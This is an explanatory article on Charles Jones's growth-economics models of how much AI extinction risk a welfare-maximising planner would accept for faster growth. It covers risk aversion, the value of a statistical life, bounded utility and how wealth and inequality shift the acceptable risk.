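# Risk aversion, living standards and bounded utility in the economics of accepting extinction risk from AI

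## How can a risk of extinction be weighed against higher living standards?

Some economists treat the decision to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) as a gamble. If it goes well, machines do much of the research, new ideas arrive faster and living standards rise far above today's. If it goes badly, people lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and everyone dies. These economists ask how high the risk of extinction could be before a society that cares about its members' welfare should refuse the gamble.

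The central work is by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets out two small models of the choice, and was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). An earlier paper, *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010), addressed the same underlying problem. It described a "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth, in which nearly every new idea makes people richer but a rare one kills a great many of them, and asked whether a society that has become rich enough should stop taking that risk. In his work on AI, Jones takes the probability of disaster as given, rather than forecasting it, and works out whether the benefits justify it. The acceptable risk can reach about one in three under one common description of people's preferences, but falls to a few percent under another.

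Seeing where that swing comes from takes some machinery, most of it older than any worry about AI.

### Gambles over income

The tools are easiest to follow when applied to a gamble with no risk of death. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asked people to imagine two jobs. One guaranteed their present family income for life. The other was equally likely to double that income or cut it by a third. The risky job pays a third more on average than the safe one, yet most people turn down gambles of this sort, according to *Stability of Risk Preference* (Sahm, 2007), which uses answers from some 12,000 respondents.

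Economists explain the refusal with expected utility. They assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good life is in that outcome, and value a gamble at the average of these utilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome. A person takes the gamble if this average is higher than the utility of turning it down. The refusal makes sense if each extra dollar of income adds less utility than the one before, which is called diminishing marginal utility. The second $40,000 a year then adds less to a person's life than the first, and each dollar lost in a pay cut is worth more to them than each dollar gained in a pay rise.

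Marginal utility, the value to a person of one more dollar of consumption, falls as consumption rises. The usual measure of how fast it falls is the risk aversion coefficient, γ (gamma). If c is consumption, meaning everything a person buys and uses in a year, marginal utility is c^(−γ). Doubling a person's consumption then cuts the value of another dollar to a half when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

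Adding up those marginal values gives the part of utility that comes from consumption, which is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the natural logarithm log c when γ is 1. At γ = 2 the expression is −1/c. If present income is set at 1, the safe job in the survey question gives −1. The risky job gives −1/2 if income doubles and −3/2 if it falls by a third, which also averages −1. A person with a γ of 2 is therefore indifferent between the jobs. Someone with log utility would accept a possible cut of up to one half, and someone whose limit is a cut of one fifth has a γ of about 3.7, on Sahm's figures.

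So a single number, γ, describes both the dislike of gambles over income and the falling value of extra income. Expected utility theory has no separate ingredient for fear of danger; people avoid gambles because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Economists can therefore learn about γ from behaviour that doesn't involve gambling. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, derived an upper limit on γ from evidence on how much people choose to work as their wages and other income change. If extra money lost its value very quickly, people would cut their hours sharply as they got richer. γ also determines how much the value of a dollar differs between people. Jones notes in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), that an extra thousand dollars is worth a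 lot to a poor person and less to a rich one. With γ at 2, a person who consumes a tenth as much as her neighbour gets a hundred times as much value from an extra dollar.

Economists call this family of utility functions CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion. "Relative" means that the stakes are proportions of what a person has, and "constant" means that a rich person and a poor one with the same γ make the same choice about the same proportional gamble. Sahm found some support for this. When respondents' income or wealth changed between interviews, their willingness to take the risky job did not measurably change. But the constancy holds only for gambles over income. When death is a possible outcome, the choice also depends on how rich the person is.

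### Putting death on the scale

A utility scale has no natural zero. Adding the same number to the utility of every outcome does not change any choice, because choices depend only on the differences in utility between outcomes. Jones uses this freedom to set the utility of being dead at zero. Flow utility, u(c), measures how good a year of life is for a person with consumption c, and a positive value means that the year is better than being dead.

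With death at zero, the expression for consumption runs into trouble. When γ is above 1, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption. At γ = 2 it is −1 for a person who consumes one unit and −0.1 for a person who consumes ten, and no amount of wealth brings it up to zero. Taken alone, it would make death preferable to any life at all, and a planner who believed it would welcome extinction. The remedy is to add a positive constant, ū ("u-bar"):

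u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Surveys about income cannot be used to estimate the size of ū, because it appears in every outcome of the choice between jobs and cancels. It does not cancel in a gamble that includes death, where it appears only in the outcomes in which people live, so its size strongly affects whether the gamble is worth taking.

When γ is above 1, flow utility is far below zero for someone close to starvation. It rises steeply with consumption, crosses zero at the point where life becomes better than death, and then flattens as it approaches the constant ū, which it never reaches. Economists call this bounded utility, because no amount of consumption can raise flow utility above ū. When γ is 1 or below, the curve still bends, but utility eventually exceeds any given level. Jones explained the flattening in 2010 with the example of sushi.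 A person who already eats it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack gains little from having it for breakfast too, and would gain more from an extra day of such meals.

### What a year of life is worth

To find the size of ū, economists need evidence on how people trade money against the risk of dying, which they summarise as the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a standard illustration. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death among them, so the VSL is $10 million. The agency stresses that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

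Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. Dividing one by the other gives $250,000 for each year. Consumption per person in the United States he puts at around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. He writes this ratio as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

where u′(c) is marginal utility. The formula comes from the same trade that the agency describes. A person who runs a small risk ε of losing a year of life stands to lose ε × u(c), while paying x dollars to remove the risk costs her x × u′(c). The most she should pay per unit of risk is therefore u(c)/u′(c), and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption. If every dollar were worth the same to her and life had no value beyond them, v would be 1. It is higher because u(c) includes the large benefit from the first dollars she spends, the ones that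 keep her fed and housed, whereas u′(c) is the value of only the last.

Recent figures still support a v of about 6, though only as a rough estimate. Analysts who follow the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now value a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. Dividing that by 40 years, and then by the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* for 2025, $61,285, gives a v of 5.8. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the department adjusts an older estimate for changes in prices and real incomes instead of making a new one each year. Dividing by 40 also treats a year of life at 79 as worth as much today as a year at 41. If people discount later years by 2% a year, the same value of a statistical life implies a v of about 9.

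The value of v determines the utility ceiling, ū. If consumption is measured so that today's US average is 1, marginal utility at that level is also 1 for any γ, so flow utility today must be 6. That requires ū = 7 when γ is 2 and ū = 6.5 when γ is 3. With log utility, ū is 6, but it isn't a ceiling because log utility is unbounded.

| Consumption (US average today = 1) | Flow utility, γ = 1 | Flow utility, γ = 2 | Flow utility, γ = 3 |
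|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.000 | 6.000 | 6.000 |
| 2 | 6.693 | 6.500 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.303 | 6.900 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.605 | 6.990 | 6.500 |
| Ceiling | none | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ at 2, then, the average American already has six-sevenths of all the flow utility that consumption could ever provide.

The same curve seems unreliable at low levels of consumption. Jones noted in 2010 that flow utility turns negative below a certain level, but he set this aside because the level was very low for plausible numbers. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, it is one-seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Jones also puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. Taken literally, the formula implies that life in those countries is much worse than death, which is absurd. The calibration is usable for people at about the US average and above, which is where the gamble that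 Jones studies starts.

### The rule for accepting the gamble

Now let a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises everyone's total expected utility, decide whether to introduce a dangerous technology. With probability δ (delta) it kills everybody at once. Otherwise it raises each person's flow utility from u₀ to u₁ for good. If the planner refuses, people have u₀ for certain. If she accepts, they have u₁ with probability 1 − δ and zero with probability δ. She should accept if

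(1 − δ)u₁ > u₀

and the risk at which the two sides are equal, the highest acceptable risk, is

δ* = 1 − u₀/u₁

δ* can also be written as (u₁ − u₀)/u₁, the gain from winning divided by the full value of the life that winning brings. Setting the utility of death to zero doesn't affect δ*. If Jones had set it to d instead, u₀ and u₁ would also have shifted by d, and the rule, now (u₁ − u₀)/(u₁ − d), would give the same δ*.

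The rule does not include the size of the population or the length of the future because each multiplies both sides equally, as long as the technology does not change how many people there are or how long they live. If it does change either, or if incomes would have grown anyway, Jones keeps the rule but replaces the yearly figures with society's total discounted utility.

If γ = 2, ū = 7 and a technology raises consumption tenfold, flow utility rises from 7 − 1/1 = 6 to 7 − 1/10 = 6.9. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. The planner would accept a 10% risk, because expected utility would be 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21, which is above today's 6, but she would refuse a 15% risk, which would reduce it to 5.87. With today's utility held at 6, the highest acceptable risk would be 28% under log utility and 7.6% with γ = 3.

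The acceptable risk is small relative to the gain in consumption because extra consumption adds less to utility when people already have plenty. The technology gives each person nine extra years' worth of today's consumption every year, while a year of life is worth only six. A planner who valued every dollar at today's rate would put flow utility after the change at 6 + 9 = 15 and would accept any risk up to 60%. With diminishing returns, however, the nine extra units add just 0.9 to flow utility. For small improvements the curvature of utility hardly matters, and δ* is close to the percentage gain in consumption divided by v. A permanent rise of 6% therefore justifies a risk of a little under 1%.

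### What the rule takes for granted

The planner in this calculation acts for one representative person, who consumes the average amount, faces the same risk as everybody else and receives a full share of the gains. Actual decisions about AI involve no such person. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design the systems may tolerate more risk than the average person does, and that people in poor countries, who stand to gain more from each extra dollar, may be more willing to gamble than Americans. Averaging hides both differences, and the rule doesn't specify whose preferences to follow.

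Expected utility also makes the harm from a risk proportional to its probability, so that a 10% chance of death is exactly ten times as bad as a 1% chance. The evidence behind the VSL comes from much smaller risks. According to the EPA, pollution rules typically change a person's annual risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones applied the $10 million figure to a 1% chance of death and got $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per head of around $86,000. A 13% risk is even further from the small risks that people reduce by buying a smoke detector. Applying the VSL to risks this large relies on the theory, with little observed behaviour to check it against.

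The rule also treats extinction as nothing more than everyone's individual death. Under it, a technology certain to kill 10% of the population is as bad as one with a 10% chance of killing everybody, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that a planner who shared the feeling might accept less risk. Public spending could be read as evidence of the opposite. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Chevalier (2025) estimated the value per life implied by US spending on asteroid defense. She assumed a generous cost of $3 billion and a cut of 1.2 in 100,000 in the ten-year chance that an asteroid wipes out the US population. The implied value of an American life was about $0.75 million, a tenth of the benchmark that Jones used. Chevalier does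 not conclude that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Voters may misjudge very small probabilities, and each country has reason to let others pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone whether they paid or not.

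## How much extinction risk does the standard model accept for faster growth?

The gamble described so far is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the first of his two models, Jones instead lets the social planner choose the number of years, T, to run a dangerous AI before switching it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. Growth and danger both come from running the AI, so the planner can't have more of one without more of the other. This fits Jones's view that AI is most likely to be dangerous in a world where it also makes people vastly richer.

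Jones simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and all the danger from the T years arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or everyone survives and consumes the new, higher amount every year from then on. Years are easier to picture, but T measures how intensively the planner uses the AI, according to a summary of Jones's May 2023 talk on the model by Markus' Academy, the Princeton lecture series that hosted it.

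### When to switch the AI off

If consumption today is c₀, T years of AI raise it to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives them is e^(−δT). There are N people, and the planner discounts future years at a rate ρ (rho), so a constant flow utility of u(c) for each of them, for ever, is worth Nu(c)/ρ to her. Expected welfare is the chance of survival times that value:

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c)

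To find the best T, suppose the planner has already decided on a certain number of years and is considering one more. The extra year brings a further chance δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ × u(c) in every future year. It also raises consumption by g × c, and since each added unit is worth the marginal utility u′(c), the benefit is g × c × u′(c). She should go on for as long as the benefit is larger than the cost. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) turns this into a comparison between g/δ and the value of a year of life, v(c). The planner should stop when consumption reaches the level c* at which

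v(c*) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ the AI benefit-cost ratio. If AI adds 10% a year to consumption and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, the ratio is 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

The size of the population cancels, as it did in the simple gamble. The discount rate also cancels, because of the simplifying assumption that survivors get the higher consumption immediately and keep it at the same level forever. A planner who cares more about the distant future therefore increases the weight on the loss and the gain in the same proportion. The discount rate would matter if the gains took decades to arrive, and it does matter in Jones's second model.

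The planner eventually stops because v rises as people get richer. Each additional year of AI raises consumption by the same percentage, but that gain is worth less and less relative to the life she must risk for it. How soon she stops depends on how fast v rises, and v rises faster when risk aversion, γ, is higher. With today's US consumption set at 1 and v at 6, v(c) is 6 + log c under log utility (γ = 1), 7c − 1 when γ is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ is 3.

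### Forty years or four and a half

With growth at 10% and an annual extinction risk of 1%, v has to rise from 6 to 10 in each case. Jones's results follow.

| γ | Consumption when the planner stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Growing 55-fold takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving all 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. Jones told SIEPR that he found this surprising.

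When γ is 2, v reaches 10 when 7c = 11, which takes an increase in consumption of only 57%. The planner reaches that level in four and a half years and accepts a total risk of about 4%. If she ran the AI for 40 years, as the log planner does, she would have a 67% chance of a flow utility of 6.98. Her expected utility would then be 4.68, much lower than the 6 people already have.

The planner also gains much less from AI when γ is higher. Under log utility, the best choice raises expected flow utility from 6 to 6.7. With γ at 2, expected flow utility rises only to 6.08, or little more than 1%, so the planner is nearly indifferent between the short run of AI she chooses and no AI at all.

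### Why a 2% risk stops everyone

If the annual extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on. A year of life is initially worth six times annual consumption (v = 6), so a 2% risk in the first year is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while the AI adds only 10%. Risk aversion doesn't affect this decision, because v starts at 6 for all three values of γ. It affects only how long the planner runs the AI if it is worth starting.

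Jones shows only two values of δ, 1% and 2%, but between them the optimal run shrinks steadily from 40 years, reaching zero at the break-even risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. At 1.25% the log planner runs the AI for 20 years, and at 1.5% for just under seven. Jones says that both 1% and 2% are well within the range of uncertainty. A log planner who thought the two equally likely would maximise expected welfare by running the AI for about seven and a half years, with a total risk of about 11%.

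Jones describes his two values of δ as "completely made up". He also assumed the 10% growth rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones calculates that reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. He told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

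Consumption at the stopping point and the total risk depend only on the ratio of the growth rate g to the annual risk δ, so 5% growth with a 0.5% annual risk gives the same answers as 10% growth with a 1% risk, except that the run lasts twice as long. Under log utility, the total risk is very sensitive to that ratio. The planner accepts more total risk when the annual risk is lower, because she runs the AI for much longer. If growth stays at 10% and the annual risk falls to 0.5%, she runs it for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%.

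With γ at 2, the total risk that the planner accepts never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the annual risk. With γ at 3, the limit is about 2.9%. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden 2024), a guide to Jones's paper for effective altruists, considers an AI that brings 30% growth with a 1% annual risk. Tripling the growth rate to 30% raises the accepted total from 33% to 55% under log utility, but only from 4.4% to 4.8% with γ at 2. The more risk-averse planner is therefore cautious whatever the invented numbers are, while the log planner's willingness to accept a 33% risk of extinction depends heavily on them.

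The accepted risk also depends on the value of a year of life today, v. If v starts at about 9, as estimated with discounting, it has to rise by only 1 to reach 10. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the log planner would stop after 10 years and accept a total risk of less than 10%. With γ at 2, she would stop within a year.

### One decision, one risk

In Jones's second model, the planner can only adopt the AI permanently or never use it. δ also changes its meaning. In the first model, it is the extinction risk for each year of running the AI, so a δ of 1% adds up to a 33% risk over 40 years. In the second, it is the total extinction risk, which people face once, at adoption. At a δ of 2%, no planner in the first model would use the AI, but some in the second would readily adopt it.

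The second model also treats growth more realistically. Consumption starts at today's level and rises gradually, at 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, so refusing no longer means stagnation. The planner adds up everyone's flow utility over the whole future, giving less weight to later years. Jones sets her effective discount rate at 2%, which includes a death rate of 1% a year. The rule for the simple gamble still holds, with these discounted totals in place of yearly utilities. If U is the total without AI and U_AI the total with it, the highest acceptable risk is

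δ* = 1 − U/U_AI

The calculation is easier to follow with averages than with totals. If γ is 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c, which has a ceiling of 7. As consumption grows, the shortfall below the ceiling, 1/c, shrinks at the rate of growth, g. Averaged over the future with the planner's weights, the shortfall is r/(r + g), where r is the effective discount rate, here 2%. With 2% growth, the average shortfall is 0.02/0.04, or 0.5, and average flow utility is 6.5. With 10% growth, the shortfall is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.167, and average flow utility is about 6.833. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6.5/6.833, or about 4.9%. The same steps reproduce the cutoffs in Jones's 2023 paper for the other values of γ.

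| γ | Average flow utility with 2% growth | Average flow utility with 10% growth | Highest acceptable risk, δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6.99 | 10.76 | 35% |
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.83 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 1.9% |

Jones uses 1.01 instead of 1 because his formula for this model requires γ to be above 1. With exactly log utility, δ* would be 36%.

He presents these cutoffs as confirming the results of the first model, and the pattern is the same. But the closeness of 35% to the earlier 33% is partly coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The 33% is the total risk that the log planner runs when she stops at the best moment, while the 35% is a break-even point, at which the gamble leaves her no better off. In the first model, the break-even point for a planner who had to take all 40 years of AI or none is 40%.

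### What 2% growth already provides

The cutoffs at higher γ are low in large part because the economy would keep growing if the planner refused AI. When γ is 2, people today have a flow utility of 6 out of a possible 7. Ordinary growth raises the average over the future to 6.5, closing half of the gap without any risk. AI can then add only another third of a unit. If the economy didn't grow without AI, the highest acceptable risk would be 12% instead of 4.9%, and with γ at 3 it would be 7% instead of 1.9%. Under log utility, background growth matters proportionally less, lowering the cutoff from 45% to 36%.

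In the first model, consumption rises only while the AI is running. Houlden added growth of 2% a year after the AI is switched off, and let the danger arrive year by year instead of all at once. With γ at 1.01, growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner no longer used the AI at all. Jones's finding that these planners would run the AI for a short time therefore depends on assuming that consumption stagnates without it.

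The growth rate under AI has only a modest effect on how much risk the more risk-averse planners accept. If AI only doubled growth, from 2% to 4%, the highest acceptable risk in the second model would be about 12% under log utility, 2.5% with γ at 2 and 1% with γ at 3. If AI raised growth to 30%, those limits would be 67%, 6.3% and 2.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the same pattern in a different model, where the danger grows as AI makes people richer. The planner there tolerates very little risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, she tolerates much more, and how much depends strongly on the growth rate. When utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption changes the acceptable risk little. Longer lives change it a great deal, but all the figures so far assume that AI has no effect on ordinary death rates.

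### Which figures to quote

Jones has summarised his results in different ways. In his October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he puts the one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth at 33% with log utility and at 2% or less with γ at 2 or 3. The 33% matches the total risk in the first model, where the danger builds up with use. The 2% fits the 1.9% cutoff for γ at 3, but not the 4.9% cutoff for γ at 2. In May 2024 he told SIEPR that more risk-averse people would accept a 4% risk if AI did not lengthen their lives.

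The first model's results are the same in Jones's drafts of September and November 2023. The second model changed afterwards, and in the version that Houlden summarised in April 2024, the planner discounts a person's own later years at one rate and the welfare of later generations at another. The cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% come from the November 2023 working paper, and those in the December 2024 journal article may differ. For γ of 2 or more, though, every figure Jones has given is 5% or less when AI brings only faster growth.

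In both models, the planner can't spend money to make the AI safer or wait while researchers work on the problem. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay using the AI until delay stops lowering the risk, and that calculations like his apply from that point. A planner with γ at 2 who faces a 10% risk today should refuse to adopt the AI now. Whether she should ever adopt it depends on how much of that risk would remain after the safety work.

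## Does being richer reduce risk-taking as much as being more risk-averse?

Most of the results so far are for a person who consumes the US average, about $40,000 a year. Jones expects people who consume very little, in the poorest countries or in the United States, to accept larger gambles with their lives for much higher living standards. He expects people who are rich or very risk-averse to accept much smaller gambles.

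However, wealth and risk aversion affect risk-taking differently. Under log utility, doubling a person's consumption hardly changes the risk she accepts. With γ at 2 or 3, doubling consumption lowers the accepted risk at least as much as raising γ by one. Among people whose consumption is well below the US average, those with a higher γ sometimes accept more risk.

### How wealth changes the value of a year of life

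Consumption affects the choice through v, the value of a year of life in years of current consumption. Dividing flow utility, ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), by u′(c)c, which equals c^(1−γ), gives

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

for any γ other than 1. Under log utility, u′(c)c equals 1 at every level of consumption, so v(c) is the same as flow utility, ū + log c.

The exponent γ − 1 determines how fast v rises with consumption. At γ = 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds only about 0.7. At γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and at γ = 3 it rises with the square. Jones points out that at γ = 5 it would rise with the fourth power.

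These differences are large in dollars. Jones sets ū so that v is 6 at the average consumption of $40,000, which means an average American values a year of life at $240,000 for every γ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 values a year at $50,000, while someone who consumes $80,000 values it at just over $1 million. With γ at 3, the two figures are $22,500 and about $2 million. Under log utility they are $106,000 and $535,000, so the value of a year rises only slightly faster than consumption.

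### Separating wealth from risk aversion

The highest acceptable risk, δ*, is the gain in flow utility divided by flow utility after the gain. Dividing both by u′(c)c expresses them in years of current consumption. Today's flow utility then becomes v. If G is the gain in the same units,

δ* = G / (v + G)

For a tenfold rise in consumption,

G = (10^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

or log 10 when γ is 1. Consumption has dropped out of G, so a change in wealth affects δ* only through v. A change in γ always affects G, and for anyone who isn't at the US average it affects v too.

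| γ | G, tenfold rise | v at half the average | v at the average | v at double the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.32 | 7.7 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 1.1 | 6 | 25.5 |

Putting these numbers into the formula gives the highest acceptable risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption. Jones doesn't publish the figures in either table. They come from applying the rule for the simple gamble to his calibration.

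| γ | Half the US average | US average | Double the US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 42% | 47% |
| 1 | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 13% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 31% | 7.6% | 1.9% |

Under log utility, someone who consumes four times as much as her neighbour accepts a 26% risk, compared with the neighbour's 30%. A person with log utility would have to consume about $460 million a year to be as cautious as an average American with a risk aversion (γ) of 2. When γ is 2, consuming four times as much cuts the acceptable risk from 26% to 6.5%, and when γ is 3, it cuts the risk from 31% to 1.9%.

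When γ is 0.5, richer people accept more risk. Flow utility is then 4 + 2√c, where the 4 is the utility of a person with no consumption at all. That is two-thirds of the average American's flow utility, which is hard to believe of someone with nothing to eat. As people get richer, the fixed 4 makes up less of their utility, so a tenfold rise in consumption raises their utility by a larger proportion. Above a γ of 5/6, a little below log utility, the effect reverses and richer people accept less risk. At exactly 5/6, the constant term ū is zero, and everyone values a year of life at six years of consumption and accepts a risk of 32%.

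### Why a higher γ can mean accepting more risk

At the US average, a higher γ always lowers the acceptable risk. But at half the average, raising γ from 2 to 3 increases the acceptable risk from 26% to 31%, slightly more than a person with log utility would accept.

This happens because changing γ requires a new value of ū, while changing consumption does not. The evidence on the value of a statistical life fixes v only at average US consumption. Two people at that average, one with a γ of 2 and the other with a γ of 3, therefore put the same value on a year of life and differ only in how much they gain from extra consumption. Halving a person's consumption makes her next dollar worth four times as much if her γ is 2, and eight times as much if it is 3. So at half the average, the person with the higher γ still gains less from a tenfold rise in consumption (G is 0.495 instead of 0.9), but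 the value she puts on a year of life is lower by a larger proportion (v is 1.1 instead of 2.5). The two effects balance at about 58% of average consumption, or $23,000 a year. Below that, down to the point where the formula breaks down, the person with a γ of 3 accepts more risk than the person with a γ of 2.

The name "risk aversion" is misleading here because γ describes how people feel about gambles over income. When the gamble is between money and survival, a high γ makes a person reluctant to risk her life if she is comfortable, but willing to risk it if she is poor.

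The reversal would disappear if people who consume half the average also valued a year of life at six times their consumption. They would then accept the same risk as the average American, 13% or 7.6%. So the claim that poorer people would take larger gambles depends on how much less they would pay for safety. Jones's calibration calculates that difference from one American figure using the formula, rather than measuring it.

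### Rich and poor facing the same gamble

For any γ of 1 or more, the formula supports the direction of Jones's inference about the poor, but it assumes that they get the same proportional gain as everybody else, which they may not. Suppose AI raises the average American's consumption tenfold but only doubles that of someone who starts at half the average. Under log utility, the poorer person would accept a 12% risk and the average person 28%, so the smaller gain far outweighs the effect of being poor. With γ at 2, the poorer person would still accept more risk, 17% against 13%, because doubling her low consumption is worth so much to her. An argument that AI is a good gamble for the world's poor therefore needs a forecast of who will receive the gains, especially if utility is close to logarithmic.

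People within one country would also disagree. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) used household surveys to compare living standards across countries. If average US consumption is $40,000 and the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, their figures for the spread of US consumption imply that a person at the 10th percentile consumes about $17,000 and a person at the 90th about $69,000. With γ at 2, the poorer person would accept a 31% risk for a tenfold rise in consumption, and the richer person 7.5%. With γ at 3, the figures are 41% and 2.6%. Under log utility they are 31% and 26%, so people could come close to agreeing.

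Whoever decides for the whole country has to combine these views somehow. If the planner added up flow utility across the actual distribution of American consumption, keeping ū the same, instead of acting for one average person, she would accept more risk:

| γ | One person at the US average | Sum over the US distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 13% | 17% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 18% |

When γ is 3, accounting for inequality more than doubles the acceptable risk and removes the difference between γ = 2 and γ = 3. Poorer Americans have much lower flow utility than the average when γ is high, so a planner who counts them sees much more to gain. The true adjustment is smaller, because a single year's spending exaggerates lasting differences between people. Even so, a good part of the caution at γ = 3 comes from assuming that everyone in the United States consumes $40,000.

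### Lives with a value below zero

These calculations also assume that the formula holds for people with little money. The formula implies that life is worse than death when flow utility is negative, which happens when consumption is below about $100 a year under log utility, $5,700 ($16 a day) when γ is 2 and $11,100 ($30 a day) when γ is 3.

Jones sets the problem aside because this level is very low. That is true for log utility, but with γ at 2 or 3 the level is above what a large part of humanity lives on. Jones and Klenow compiled country figures, mostly from surveys in the early and middle 2000s, on average income, the share of income spent on consumption and the spread of consumption across people. With the same bell-curve assumption as before, these figures give the following rough estimates of how many people fell below the level.

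| Country | Average consumption (US = 100) | Share with flow utility below zero, γ = 2 | Share with flow utility below zero, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Mexico | 28 | 23% | 62% |
| Brazil | 17 | 56% | 86% |
| China | 7 | 94% | over 99% |
| India | 5 | over 99% | over 99% |

China and India had more than a third of the world's people in those years, so a γ of 2 implies that at least a third of humanity would have been better off dead. In sub-Saharan Africa, average income was 4.4% of the American level in 2007. With γ at 3, the zero point is 28% of average US consumption, while the average income of people in the 152 countries that Jones and Klenow covered was 23% of the US figure. China and India have since grown much faster than the United States, so the share of their people below the zero point is lower today, but the calibration would be just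 as wrong if it failed only for people in 2005.

The problem also distorts the acceptable risk for people just above the zero point. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $8,000 a year would accept a 69% chance of death for a tenfold rise in consumption, and someone who consumes $6,000 would accept 95%. At $4,000 the formula gives 150%, which is impossible as a probability and implies that the person would choose certain death over her present life. So part of the poor's apparent willingness to gamble comes from applying a utility curve that Jones fitted to Americans, which falls below zero at low levels of consumption.

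A planner who applied the same curve to the whole world would make a worse mistake. With γ at 2, someone who consumes a fiftieth of the US average, roughly the level in the least developed countries, has a flow utility of −43. It takes more than seven average Americans, at 6 each, to offset that. With enough people that poor, total utility would be negative and the planner would welcome extinction, even though the same γ makes her cautious when she considers only Americans. Under log utility, the same person has a flow utility of about 2.1, and the total stays positive.

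### How economists deal with the problem

The standard reference is *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (Rosen 1988), by the University of Chicago economist Sherwin Rosen. It begins with a person who has no heirs and lives on her wealth. She belongs to a large group whose members share out the wealth of those who die. If her consumption is below the zero point, she prefers death. Just above that point, she prefers being alive but would still pay to lower her chance of survival, because the larger share she would receive if she lived is worth more to her than the safety she gives up. This range ends where v reaches 1, which in Jones's calibration happens at consumption of $270 a year under log utility, $11,400 when γ is 2 and $19,200 when γ is 3.

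Rosen concluded that a person below that point does best by gambling, accepting just enough risk of death to consume, if she survives, at the level where v is 1. With γ at 2, someone with $5,700 has a flow utility of zero. An even chance of death or $11,400 gives her an expected utility of 1.75. If such gambles are available, the part of the utility curve below zero no longer matters, because a straight line from zero to the curve at $11,400 replaces it.

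This makes the mathematics consistent, but it also implies that people on $5,700 a year should be glad to take an even chance of death in return for twice the money. Jones cites Rosen for the point that v may not fall below 1, but Rosen himself limited this result to people living on wealth. People who work lose their earnings when they die, so they have a reason to pay for survival even where v is below 1. For someone who lives entirely on wages, a year of life is worth v times her consumption, which is positive whenever flow utility is positive. Most of the world's poor live on what they earn, so values of v between 0 and 1 are possible for them, but flow utility below zero is still a problem.

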